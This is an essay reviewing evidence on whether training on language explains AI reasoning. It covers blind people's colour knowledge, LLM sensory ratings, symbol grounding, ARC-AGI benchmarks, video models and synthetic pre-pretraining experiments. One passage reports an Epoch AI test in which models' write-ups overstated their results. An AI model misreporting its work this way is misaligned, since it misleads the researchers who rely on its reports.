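*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later study in which Judy Kim and colleagues looked more closely at colour. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, while practically all the sighted ones did. Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to have the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar judgments about invented objects, which they could not have seen or heard described before. About half of each group said that objects like stop signs get their colours from convention, and a quarter said that the colour makes the object easier to see.

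A blind person who has never heard that bananas are yellow, or has forgotten it, may still expect two bananas to be the same color, because she can infer that from what she knows about fruit.

Blind people don't always use what they know about colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but ignored colour when sorting them. Language may also pass on odder associations. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind since early in life think of red as heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

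### The same knowledge in patterns of words

In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied that Kim and colleagues had dismissed descriptions too soon. Lewis and colleagues used simple algorithms that learn a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so researchers can compare the distance between "shark" and "skin" with the distance between "shark" and "feathers". The distances between animal names correlated modestly with how both blind and sighted people had sorted the animals. The vectors also reflected which animals are biologically related, so blind people could have learned from language the categories they reason from.

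These algorithms captured much less about colour than about shape. This helps with a question Kim and colleagues could not fully resolve, which is why blind people also know more about shape. Touch might explain it. The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description because she has felt other shapes, but could not learn a colour this way because she has never felt anything like one. However, people seldom need to say that a crow is black, even though it is easy to say, and the algorithms show the same gap without a sense of touch, so the text itself may be enough to explain it.

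According to *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, by Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, smaller LLMs sometimes give green as the colour of a banana because writers mention unusual colours more often than typical ones. GPT-4 gets even obscure colours right, such as brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. Blind people, by contrast, often disagree with sighted people about arbitrary colour facts but understand the reasons behind colours well. An LLM is trained on enough text to pick up the arbitrary facts, so a correct answer about a colour reveals little about how it reasons.

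Hauptman and colleagues therefore set a task that depends on reasons. They asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs, such as a fairy tale book, which benefits from many colours, and an instruction manual, which doesn't. Both groups of people and GPT-4 gave higher numbers for the objects that benefit. Blind people's answers correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, while GPT-4's correlated at 0.5 with both blind and sighted people's answers.

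GPT-4's differences within pairs correlated with those of blind people (0.6) but not reliably with those of sighted people (0.23). Hauptman and colleagues may be right that GPT-4 and blind people learn about colour in partly different ways, but 30 pairs are too few to show it. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.23 runs from about −0.14 to 0.55, which includes the correlation of 0.51 between blind and sighted people. GPT-4's explanations don't show it either, since it justified one answer about manuals with "Most I've seen", a phrase it must have learned from people who can see.

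Researchers also disagree about what GPT-4 was trained on. Hauptman and colleagues call their version text-only, but others count GPT-4 as having trained on images. This version may have learned from both text and images but accepted only text as input. If so, its answers can't show that text alone is enough.

### Comparing colours, sounds and tastes

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate how similar pairs of sensations are. Each prompt described the sensations only in text and included three examples of human ratings. Colours, for example, appeared as web colour codes such as #FF0000 for red. For the GPT model the researchers highlighted in each modality, the correlation with human judgments was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.84 for colour,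 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of musical instruments.

The 0.57 for consonants is better than it looks, because people's ratings of consonants were not very consistent. The researchers estimated how reliable the ratings were by splitting the human participants into two halves and measuring how well the halves matched. The estimate was 0.63 for consonants and 0.95 for pitch, which suggests to them that GPT-4 did about as well as people on both.

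The ratings also reproduced some well-known features of perception. People hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, and the models rated them that way too. Mapping GPT-4's colour ratings, with similar colours close together, produced the colour wheel. GPT-4 also divided the blues differently in Russian and English. In Russian, it gave *siniy* and *goluboy* separate regions, though not exactly the same ones as Russian speakers.

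High correlations are less impressive when the descriptions given to the model contain much of the answer. The eight tones in the loudness test ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, and subtracting one tone's level from another's would probably predict people's judgments well. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so a model can recognise one from the numbers and music theory. Marjieh and colleagues partly addressed this problem by replacing the colour codes with names such as "amber", and the correlation fell only to 0.79. With just the words that people associate with each colour, it was still 0.53. The models had therefore learned a good deal about how colours relate, which they could use without arithmetic.

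### How people experience words through their bodies

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test, based on human ratings of about 4,400 words. Volunteers had rated, for example, how pleasant a flower is and how much they experience it by smell and, separately, through actions of the torso. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The models at first responded that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked what "human beings" experience.

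Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings resembled a person's ratings less closely than another person's did. The table shows how often they found no reliable evidence that the model's were less similar. Each comparison is between people and one model on one feature.

| Kind of feature | Comparisons | Model as close as another person | Of these, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, such as pleasantness or size | 28 | 16 | 7 |
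| Sensory | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 | 2 |

The further a feature was from what people usually write about, the worse the models did. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may have been especially poor because people describe their movements less often or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body, but the study can't separate these explanations. The ratings are also an indirect measure, because a model could misjudge how much people use their torsos with flowers and still give good instructions for planting a rose.

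*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports similar results for sensory ratings. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's than smaller models' were, but every model differed from people more than people differed from one another.

Most of the models that Xu and colleagues tested date from 2023, and current LLMs may well do better. But a higher score today would not show how much a model can learn from text alone, because the leading models are now usually trained on images too.

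### What images add

Xu and colleagues also compared each company's image-trained model with its text-only one. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was greatest for features that people associate with sight, such as how easy something is to picture. The strength of that association accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement across features. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, suggest testing other senses in the same way, with models that learn from sounds or smells.

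However, images may not be the main cause. GPT-4 was a better model than GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the companies disclose too little to isolate the effect of images. Gemini had trained on images and video, yet it did not match people on any of the 11 sensory and motor features. DeepSeek-V3, which handles only text, did about as well as GPT-4.

Marjieh and colleagues' results also suggest that images contributed little. GPT-4 improved on the earlier models by about as much for pitch (0.16) as for colour (0.15), although pictures contain no information about pitch. GPT-4 also did about as well with colour names as with the colours themselves. Its correlation with people was 0.77 when it saw the colours, slightly lower than with names, but this small difference doesn't mean much because the image test gave it no examples and took only one rating per pair.

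A model can also learn from images and then make poor use of them. In 2026, Xie and Alanwar gave conflicting images and text to six models that accept both. An ideal observer gives more weight to the more reliable source, so it would trust the text more if the image were blurred. The models shifted in the right direction, but only 11 to 82 per cent as far as they should have, and many answers copied the text.

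### Whether words need grounding

These experiments address the old philosophical question of whether relations among words can amount to meaning, which Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. In his example, someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up every character but finds only more characters. Harnad concluded that symbols need a connection to the senses.

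Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this argument to language models in 2020. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because its training data contains the expressions but not what speakers intended by them. William Merrill and colleagues, whose formal analysis Xie and Alanwar summarise, reached a more qualified conclusion. They found that a learner can emulate meaning from assertions alone if expressions keep the same value wherever they appear, but that the task can become impossible to compute if their values change with context.

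Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to a thinker's other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual-role semantics. On this view, "lemon" means what it does partly because of its links with fruit, sourness and juice, which a model can learn from text. Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, however, argue that models that learn from patterns of words can approximate people's judgments of similarity but lack the perceptions, goals and beliefs that people's words express.

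The colour wheel partly supports Piantadosi and Hill. A model trained on text can recover how colours relate to one another, which is more than the dictionary example suggests. But swapping every colour with its opposite would leave those relations unchanged, so similarity ratings can't show whether anything connects the model's "red" to red things, or whether links with words like "blood" are enough to make that connection.

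The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2024 that a being with no senses could in principle think, though not about everything. If he is right, a model's lack of senses doesn't prove that it can't reason. It may still be unable to think about what red looks like, but that would rarely matter for work such as writing proofs or contracts.

### What text can pass on without perception

Without perception, learners inherit knowledge from language best when the facts are connected to each other. People write a great deal about what kinds of things there are, what causes what and what objects are for, and a learner can use this knowledge to infer things nobody has told her. Blind people know that an ostrich has feathers this way, and word patterns contain many of the same categories. Arbitrary facts are harder for people to inherit through language, but an LLM is trained on so much text that it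 overcomes much of the difficulty.

Learning about the world from language works worst for details that writers leave out and that no general rule predicts, such as how a hippo's skin differs from a bear's or how the body shifts when someone lifts a heavy box. Text is efficient to learn from because it is compressed, but that compression removes many of these details. Blind people can learn some of them by touching and doing things, so their success doesn't prove that a text-only model could learn them too.

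Training on images can supply facts about appearance that text leaves out, but a photograph of someone lifting a box doesn't show how heavy the box feels. And if a model reasons better about the physical world because it was trained on images, language alone doesn't explain that ability.

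## How AI systems trained with and without language compare

Rothschild's claim that only systems trained extensively on language are good general reasoners would be wrong if LLMs turned out to reason badly outside a few subjects, or if a system without language caught up with them. In a note from May 2026, Rothschild says that a chapter written now would have to discuss two newer kinds of system: reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and systems that learn from video, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2. He doesn't think either would change his basic argument.

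### What language-trained systems can do

In 2024 Rothschild thought LLMs were particularly weak at precise reasoning in logic and mathematics and at keeping track of a long argument. By late 2026 mathematics was one of their greatest strengths. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in any network that stays in one piece when any single link is cut, some collection of loops passes along every link exactly twice. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions that OpenAI settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed.

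Proofs are evidence of depth in one subject, but the Remote Labor Index is better evidence of breadth because it tests AI agents on a variety of freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which judges find its work at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

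Even the best agent therefore falls short on most of the projects, and LLMs can be surprisingly poor at tasks close to their strengths. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans, which the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. The models' write-ups also overstated the results.

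In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of machine reasoning, suggests that this unevenness arises because LLMs do well when their training covers a subject thoroughly and a program can check exactly whether an answer is right. The foundation also claims that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of the subject, which is overstated, since people also reason better about things they know. The explanation fits the proofs, which a computer can check line by line, but it fits the freelance projects less well because no program can determine whether a client will like a design.

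None of these weaknesses threatens the first half of Rothschild's claim. LLMs now far exceed the modest bar he set.

### Learning a game without instructions

Rothschild said in 2024 that no AI system could get up to speed on a new video game as fast as a person. The Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test measures almost exactly this ability. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click cells. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers also leave out letters, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go".

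The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level that a system completes, it is:

S = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions taken by the median person who completed the level on a first attempt, and a is the number the system took. A system that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. A system that uses fewer actions than the person scores slightly more, up to a cap, and later levels count for more than early ones.

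In March 2026 the best LLM on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores and those Faisal reports from December. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. In the other set-up, the developer's own software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves.

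| Model | Standard set-up (%) | With reasoning preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not reported |

The comparison with humans is a little less demanding than it sounds. The Foundation says people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. Counting actions also ignores the thinking between them. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the human testers earned at most about $20 a game. Still, Rothschild's standard was how much practice a player needs, and Astra needs no more than a person does.

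Astra's result therefore disproves Rothschild's remark that no AI system can do this, but it does not refute his main claim, because Astra was trained on language. If anything, the result supports that claim, since a language-trained system mastered a test designed to avoid language. ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned each game into logical rules and tracked them in its own shorthand. Rothschild could call this the kind of symbolic thought he expects language to encourage, though an invented notation is not a natural language.

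The strongest language-free player on record in these games is StochasticGoose, from the company Tufa Labs, which won a trial contest in the summer of 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* reports that it completed 18 levels and scored 12.58 per cent. Smit's *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* explains that a small image-processing network learned during play which actions were likely to change the picture, and the program tried those first. This is more efficient than pressing keys at random, but it involves no understanding of what the game is about. ARC Prize later acknowledged that brute force could beat some of the trial games without any reasoning.

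A year later Tufa Labs won again, this time with a language model. ARC Prize (2026) describes its entry, The Duck, as a small LLM that plays each game by writing and running short Python programs. The second- and third-place entries also used language models. This is mild evidence for Rothschild's view, because contestants could use any kind of system. But they could download a capable LLM for free, and nobody offers a language-free network with comparable training.

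### Predicting video in the abstract

A video predictor that showed a good grasp of causes, agents and number without any training on language would also refute Rothschild. The best candidate is V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained on more than a million hours of internet video.

V-JEPA 2 uses an encoder to turn patches of video into vectors, and it learns by predicting these vectors instead of pixels. During training, some patches are hidden, and a second part of the system predicts their vectors from the visible patches. The error is the total absolute difference between the predicted vectors and those that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the whole clip. The system can therefore learn the path of a ball and ignore the exact position of every blade of grass behind it.

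The researchers then trained another network on less than 62 hours of video from robots to predict the results of a robot arm's movements. A person supplies a picture of the desired result, and the system searches for movements it predicts will produce that result. It worked in two laboratories where it had collected no data. Xie and Alanwar report that it succeeded at picking up and placing objects 65 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the object.

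V-JEPA 2 learned a useful amount about physical cause and effect without training on text. It also learned something about people. When predicting what someone in a kitchen would do next, it included the right action among its five best guesses about 40 per cent of the time, far more often than earlier systems had. These are real but narrow inferences in two of the domains that Rothschild cares about. For example, the robot can move a cup towards a place shown in a picture, but a person has to choose the place.

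Language plays a small part even in this system. Assran and colleagues selected many of the videos for their resemblance to existing collections of human actions, and to test the kitchen predictions they trained an extra component on people's labels. To have the system answer questions about videos, they attached an LLM to it. The combined system did very well, scoring 84.0 on one test, but it is no longer language-free.

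V-JEPA 2 also comes close to separating language from abstraction, since the vectors it predicts are a kind of wordless summary. It hasn't become a general reasoner, but its encoder has only about a billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than leading LLMs have. GPT-2, a 2019 LLM of roughly that size, also had limited reasoning ability.

Xie and Alanwar report that networks trained only on images, without captions, now match or beat CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, in tests that involve answering questions about pictures. These tests still require a language model to read and answer the questions. Xie and Alanwar also describe a vision model that plans in sequences of images and beats text-based planning on spatial tasks. This is a clearer case of reasoning without words, though in a single domain.

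### Video generators as reasoners

Systems that generate realistic video seem closer to what Rothschild had in mind, because they show what happens next. Three sets of tests from 2026 measured whether these systems can solve problems this way, for example by drawing the route through a maze.

*VGI-Bench* (2026) tests video generators on 810 problems of 27 kinds and requires every stage of the video to make sense, including the last frame. The best generator, Seedance 2.0, solved 51.0 per cent. These generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. The researchers found that later steps mostly tidied up the first guess and seldom corrected reasoning mistakes.

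The same generation of systems did worse on other tests. In *How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026), leading generators, including Seedance 2.0, succeeded on less than 25 per cent of the tasks that depend on logic and on almost none that require interaction. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) scored appearance separately from reasoning. Kling 1.6, an older generator, got 77.0 per cent for visual quality but 1.6 per cent for reaching the right answer, so a viewer could easily mistake its smooth video for a sign of understanding.

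These generators are a poor test of Rothschild's claim because they follow written prompts and developers usually train them on captioned clips. Rothschild points out that OpenAI's Sora relied on an LLM. If a generator like this began to reason well, he could credit its language training. Their failures give his claim little support, since they have had some language training. He could reply that captions provide far less language than an LLM's training data. That is probably right, but the comparison would then be between more and less language, rather than between language and none.

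### Small networks that solve abstract puzzles

Some of the most interesting language-free systems are very small. The Foundation's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, are sets of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, such as a pattern with gaps and the same pattern completed. The solver has to work out the rule, which is different for every puzzle, and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

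*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small network that learned only from the puzzles, training for an hour and a half on one graphics card. ARC Prize (2025) describes CompressARC, which trains on one puzzle at a time by looking for the shortest description of it. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters trained from scratch.

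| System | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20–34 | 4 |
| Vakde's network | 44 | 7 |
| AlexNot | not reported | 13.33 |
| 76-million-parameter network | not reported | 35.69 |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. But a system trained without language can evidently infer some new rules from a few examples. According to the Foundation, LLMs with only pretraining still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, even though they were trained on a large part of the internet.

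Whether this counts against Rothschild depends on how we read him. He says his claim would be false if someone built the game player, the video predictor, or any other language-free system that performs a task that "would seem to require strong general reasoning". The ARC puzzles seemed to require it when they appeared, and the Foundation presents them as tests of fluid intelligence. But Vakde's network can only colour in grids, so it is reasonable to conclude that these puzzles need less general reasoning than they seemed to.

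But a defender of Rothschild could say the same about any task that a narrow system learns to do, so this third way of refuting him is too loose to be much use. His other two are better because they require speed on unfamiliar games or competence at several kinds of inference at once, and a system that does only one thing can't meet either requirement.

### What else differs between the systems

As of the end of 2026, Rothschild's claim still holds for existing AI systems. Every system known to reason well across many subjects has been trained extensively on language. This does not establish that language is the reason, because language-trained systems also differ from the others in many other ways.

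AI systems trained with language have had far more money and computing power than those trained without it. Text made useful products early, and these attracted investment that paid for larger models and better training. A company training models on silent video would have had little to sell in the meantime. The Foundation expects AI to master new fields first where the investment pays off, which would produce the same pattern of success whether or not language mattered.

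LLMs also learn from a great deal besides ordinary language. Their training usually includes computer code and often images, followed by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems and rewards correct ones. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how important this other training can be. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, though both had trained on enormous amounts of text, so language training can't explain the difference.

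The Foundation credits the earlier breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 to models that reason at length before answering. Rothschild takes the success of reasoning models as support for his view, presumably because so much of their reasoning is in words. Their success supports his view only if it depends on the reasoning being in words, and the scores don't show whether it does.

Practice on similar puzzles is another possible explanation. The Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC puzzles written as grids of numbers, without saying which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as the puzzles do, so it had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and check the answers automatically. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to be harder to prepare for, and the ones used for scoring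 are not public. But anyone can play the 25 public examples and build more in the same style.

The software around a model also affects its test scores. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by turning on two settings, one that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and another that summarised long sessions. No leading model had got past the first level of one game on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. Since two settings can change one model's results this much, a gap between two entirely different systems is hard to attribute to their training data.

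Another problem is that most tests of general reasoning are in words. V-JEPA 2 can't attempt the Remote Labor Index because it can't read a client's instructions, and a person who spoke no English would do badly for the same reason. But LLMs now also do best on wordless games, so the advantage of language-trained systems isn't just an effect of testing them in words.

These confounds weaken the evidence for Rothschild's view more than they would weaken evidence against it. A single general reasoner trained without language would refute him, however much money went into it. The absence of one supports him only to the extent that people have tried hard to build it, and so far they have put much more effort into systems trained on text. Xie and Alanwar similarly argue that comparing designs on benchmarks can't settle where language belongs inside a model, because the answer changes with the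 design and the training data.

### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test would start with networks of the same size and design and vary only what they learn from. Giving each the same amount of data would put a network trained on film at a disadvantage, because one short scene takes up as much storage as written accounts of whole lifetimes. Equal computing power is a better standard, since Rothschild's explanation is that language lets a network reason with less computation.

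Suppose one network is trained only on silent film, with any visible writing blurred out. A second is trained on the film with a written commentary. A third gets a wordless summary, perhaps a record of where each person and object is and what touches what. All three then get the same amount of practice on wordless problems that a program can check, and use the same memory software. They are tested on new games without instructions and on predicting what comes next in unfamiliar film, such as how many biscuits will be left on a plate, or which cupboard someone will open to get jam that was moved while she was out.

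If the network trained with commentary did far better than the other two, that would be strong evidence for Rothschild's claim. If the network trained with wordless summaries did just as well, abstraction rather than language would explain the improvement. If silent film were enough, his claim would be false. Running this test at the scale of a leading LLM would require paying for three enormous training runs, two of which might not produce a marketable model.

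## Training experiments that change how much language a model receives

Small versions of this test are affordable. Researchers can train a network with a few hundred million parameters many times, changing only the training data. They can train it on artificial data before the text, remove text, or keep the amount of text the same and change the reasoning in it. If learning to predict any richly structured data leads to general reasoning, wordless data should be able to replace much of the text. If general reasoning depends instead on the reasoning recorded in text, two equally large collections of English text could produce models that reason very differently.

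### Patterns on a grid

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used pre-pretraining data that contains no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states by the same rule, based on the cells around them. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network. Lee and colleagues used a 12-by-12 grid with ten possible states per cell. For each run, they gave the network random weights, filled the grid at random and let it evolve. Some rules produce grids that are trivial to predict, and others produce near chaos. To discard the predictable runs, they compressed each run with gzip, a file-compression program, and kept those that shrank by less than half.

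To turn a run into a prediction task, they cut each grid into 36 squares of two cells by two. Each of the four cells can have ten states, so the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens. They wrote out the squares row by row, one grid after another, with a marker at the start and end of each grid. The language model then predicts the next token. The four cells in a square depend on a small area of the previous grid, about 38 tokens back. Every run has a different rule, so the model has to work out the rule from the grids it has seen and apply it to the next one.

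Lee and colleagues trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million automaton tokens, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. They measured the result mainly by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

A model with a perplexity of 20 is as unsure about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text, ended with a perplexity 6 per cent lower than the same model without the automata. It also reached the ordinary model's final score 1.6 times as fast. In another comparison, training first on the 164 million automaton tokens led to a perplexity about 5 per cent lower than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

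The gains in reasoning were uneven. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, a 1.6-billion-parameter model given 32 attempts at each problem solved 37.9 per cent with the automata and 36.6 per cent without. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of tasks, the scores after four attempts were 36.5 per cent with the automata and 25.9 per cent without. A programming test showed no reliable difference.

Lee and colleagues suspect that text is good training data because of its structure rather than its meaning, and they hope eventually to train models almost entirely on artificial data. But in their experiment, the automata made up less than 0.2 per cent of the largest model's training data, and the rest was text. Training on automata first could make language training more efficient without being able to replace it.

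### A better start for the comparison model

Even the gain in efficiency is disputed. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of the automaton experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of web text, and found a 5.4 per cent improvement in perplexity, similar to Lee and colleagues' result. A language model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and before training these vectors contain random numbers. When Stern and colleagues reduced the spread of those numbers from 1 to 0.02 in both models, the model trained without automata improved by 9.0 per cent, a larger gain than the automata had produced, and the difference between the two models disappeared.

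Lee and colleagues had tried to rule out something like this by giving one comparison model starting weights with simple statistics similar to those that automaton training produces. Automaton training still led to better results. But they didn't search for the best starting weights for a model that learns only from text, and Stern and colleagues say earlier studies kept the choice of starting weights fixed.

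In further experiments with a 336-million-parameter model, the benefit appeared only when text was scarce. Training first on automata or matched brackets helped even against the best comparison model when the model received 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but not when it received 1 billion. The smaller amounts are within the range of words that Frank estimates a person takes in by age 20, so a learner with a human-sized supply of language may gain more from structure it has already learned, as a child might. However, these models could barely do the benchmarks. At 50 million tokens, training first on brackets raised an average score over 22 tests from 0.024 to 0.032.

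Stern and colleagues also tested whether artificial data justifies the computing power it uses. They fixed the total amount of computing and used 1, 5 or 10 per cent of it for artificial data. In one series they had only 100 million tokens of text, so the alternative was to train on the same text again. Repeating the text gave better predictions than any of the artificial data. This mildly supports Rothschild's view that language is unusually efficient to learn from, though the main measure was how well a model predicts web text, which clearly favours training on web text.

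The models also got worse at predicting automata and brackets as soon as training on text began. The same thing happened when the first stage was computer code. Forgetting automata could be harmless, since they never appear again in training, but much of the vocabulary of code also appears in ordinary text. Mixing the artificial data in throughout training prevented the forgetting but did not significantly improve the prediction of text.

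### What brackets and logic leave behind

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result with larger models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. Their main artificial data was strings of brackets such as "( [ ( ] ) )", in which every opening bracket has a partner but pairs may cross. They tested the models on ten benchmarks covering reading, science, common sense and predicting a passage's last word. At 3 billion parameters, brackets raised the average score by 1.3 points across four mixtures of training text, and automata raised it by 1.2. The same number of extra training steps on ordinary text barely changed the average.

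Earlier researchers thought brackets helped because nested pairs resemble the structure of sentences. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this by having models pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, and only one of 12 comparisons showed a stable gain. Scores on a test that required repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text improved in all 12. Results from artificial data that asked models to delete repeated tokens fit this pattern. That task requires knowing whether a token has appeared before but not where, and it lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points. Brackets and automata seem to give models practice at finding the right earlier item in a long sequence, which is useful for reasoning but only part of it. Lee and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since most of the benefit they found lay in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions.

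Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, came closer to teaching reasoning. They generated derivations in formal logic from 247 rules, such as the one that gives Q from "P implies Q" and P. Their model received the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and had to write the next step. After training on 2.5 billion tokens of these derivations and then about 100 billion tokens of text, it scored 87.4 per cent on 17 basic tasks ranging from word endings to reading comprehension. A model trained only on text scored 77.3 per cent, and one trained on brackets before text scored 80.3 per cent.

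The comparison probably favours the models with an artificial first stage somewhat, because Cheng and colleagues kept only the tasks on which at least one of those models reached 80 per cent. They would have dropped any task that only the ordinary model could do. The difference in perplexity was about 1 per cent, and brackets produced the same difference.

| Study | First stage | Parameters | Language tokens | Effect of the first stage |
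|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Automata | 3 billion | 98 billion | Perplexity 6% lower |
| Stern and colleagues | Automata or brackets | 881 million | 49.5 billion | No improvement |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Brackets | 3 billion | 100 billion | Benchmarks up 1.2 or 1.6 points |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Brackets | 7 billion | 75.5 billion | Benchmarks up 1.0 point |
| Cheng and colleagues | Logic | 254 million | 100 billion | Perplexity 1% lower |

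*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports larger savings in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. When the first 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the training data was simple algorithmic data, the models matched ordinarily trained ones using 55 per cent of the usual web text, 67 per cent of the code or 86 per cent of the mathematics.

The table doesn't settle the dispute, because the studies measured different things. Yamaguchi and colleagues added the bracket stage on top of full text training, at about 1 per cent extra computing, and did not vary the starting weights. Stern and colleagues reduced text training to free up the computing for the added stage. Settling the dispute would require running Yamaguchi's benchmarks on large models with the best starting weights for each. The dispute matters less for the question of what makes LLMs reason, because no model in these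 studies learned to reason from artificial data alone.

### Habits recorded in text

Other experiments keep the language but change its content. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two LLMs of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 4, 6 and 10 can reach 28 with (10 − 6 + 3) × 4. Both models were poor at the game at first, but after the same reinforcement learning, Qwen got about 60 per cent right and Llama about 30 per cent.

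Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either. Gandhi and colleagues therefore first trained Llama briefly on worked solutions that showed these habits, and it then improved as much as Qwen did during reinforcement learning. Worked solutions with the same habits but wrong answers helped just as much. Solutions of the same length made of placeholder tokens did not help, so being able to write more before answering wasn't enough.

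These solutions were all for Countdown, so they might have taught Llama something about the game itself. Gandhi and colleagues' last experiment used mathematical web pages instead. They sorted the pages by whether the writer checked results, backtracked, set subgoals or worked backwards from the goal. An LLM rewrote both groups in the same question-and-answer format, and each set had 8.3 million tokens. Llama trained on the pages that showed these habits went on to match Qwen at Countdown, while Llama trained on the other pages improved little.

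This is good evidence that recorded reasoning matters, because both sets were English text about mathematics with the same length and format. Pages where people check their work may still differ in other ways, such as containing harder problems. Llama had also already trained on a vast amount of ordinary text, so the experiment can't show how useful the same habits would be to a network without language.

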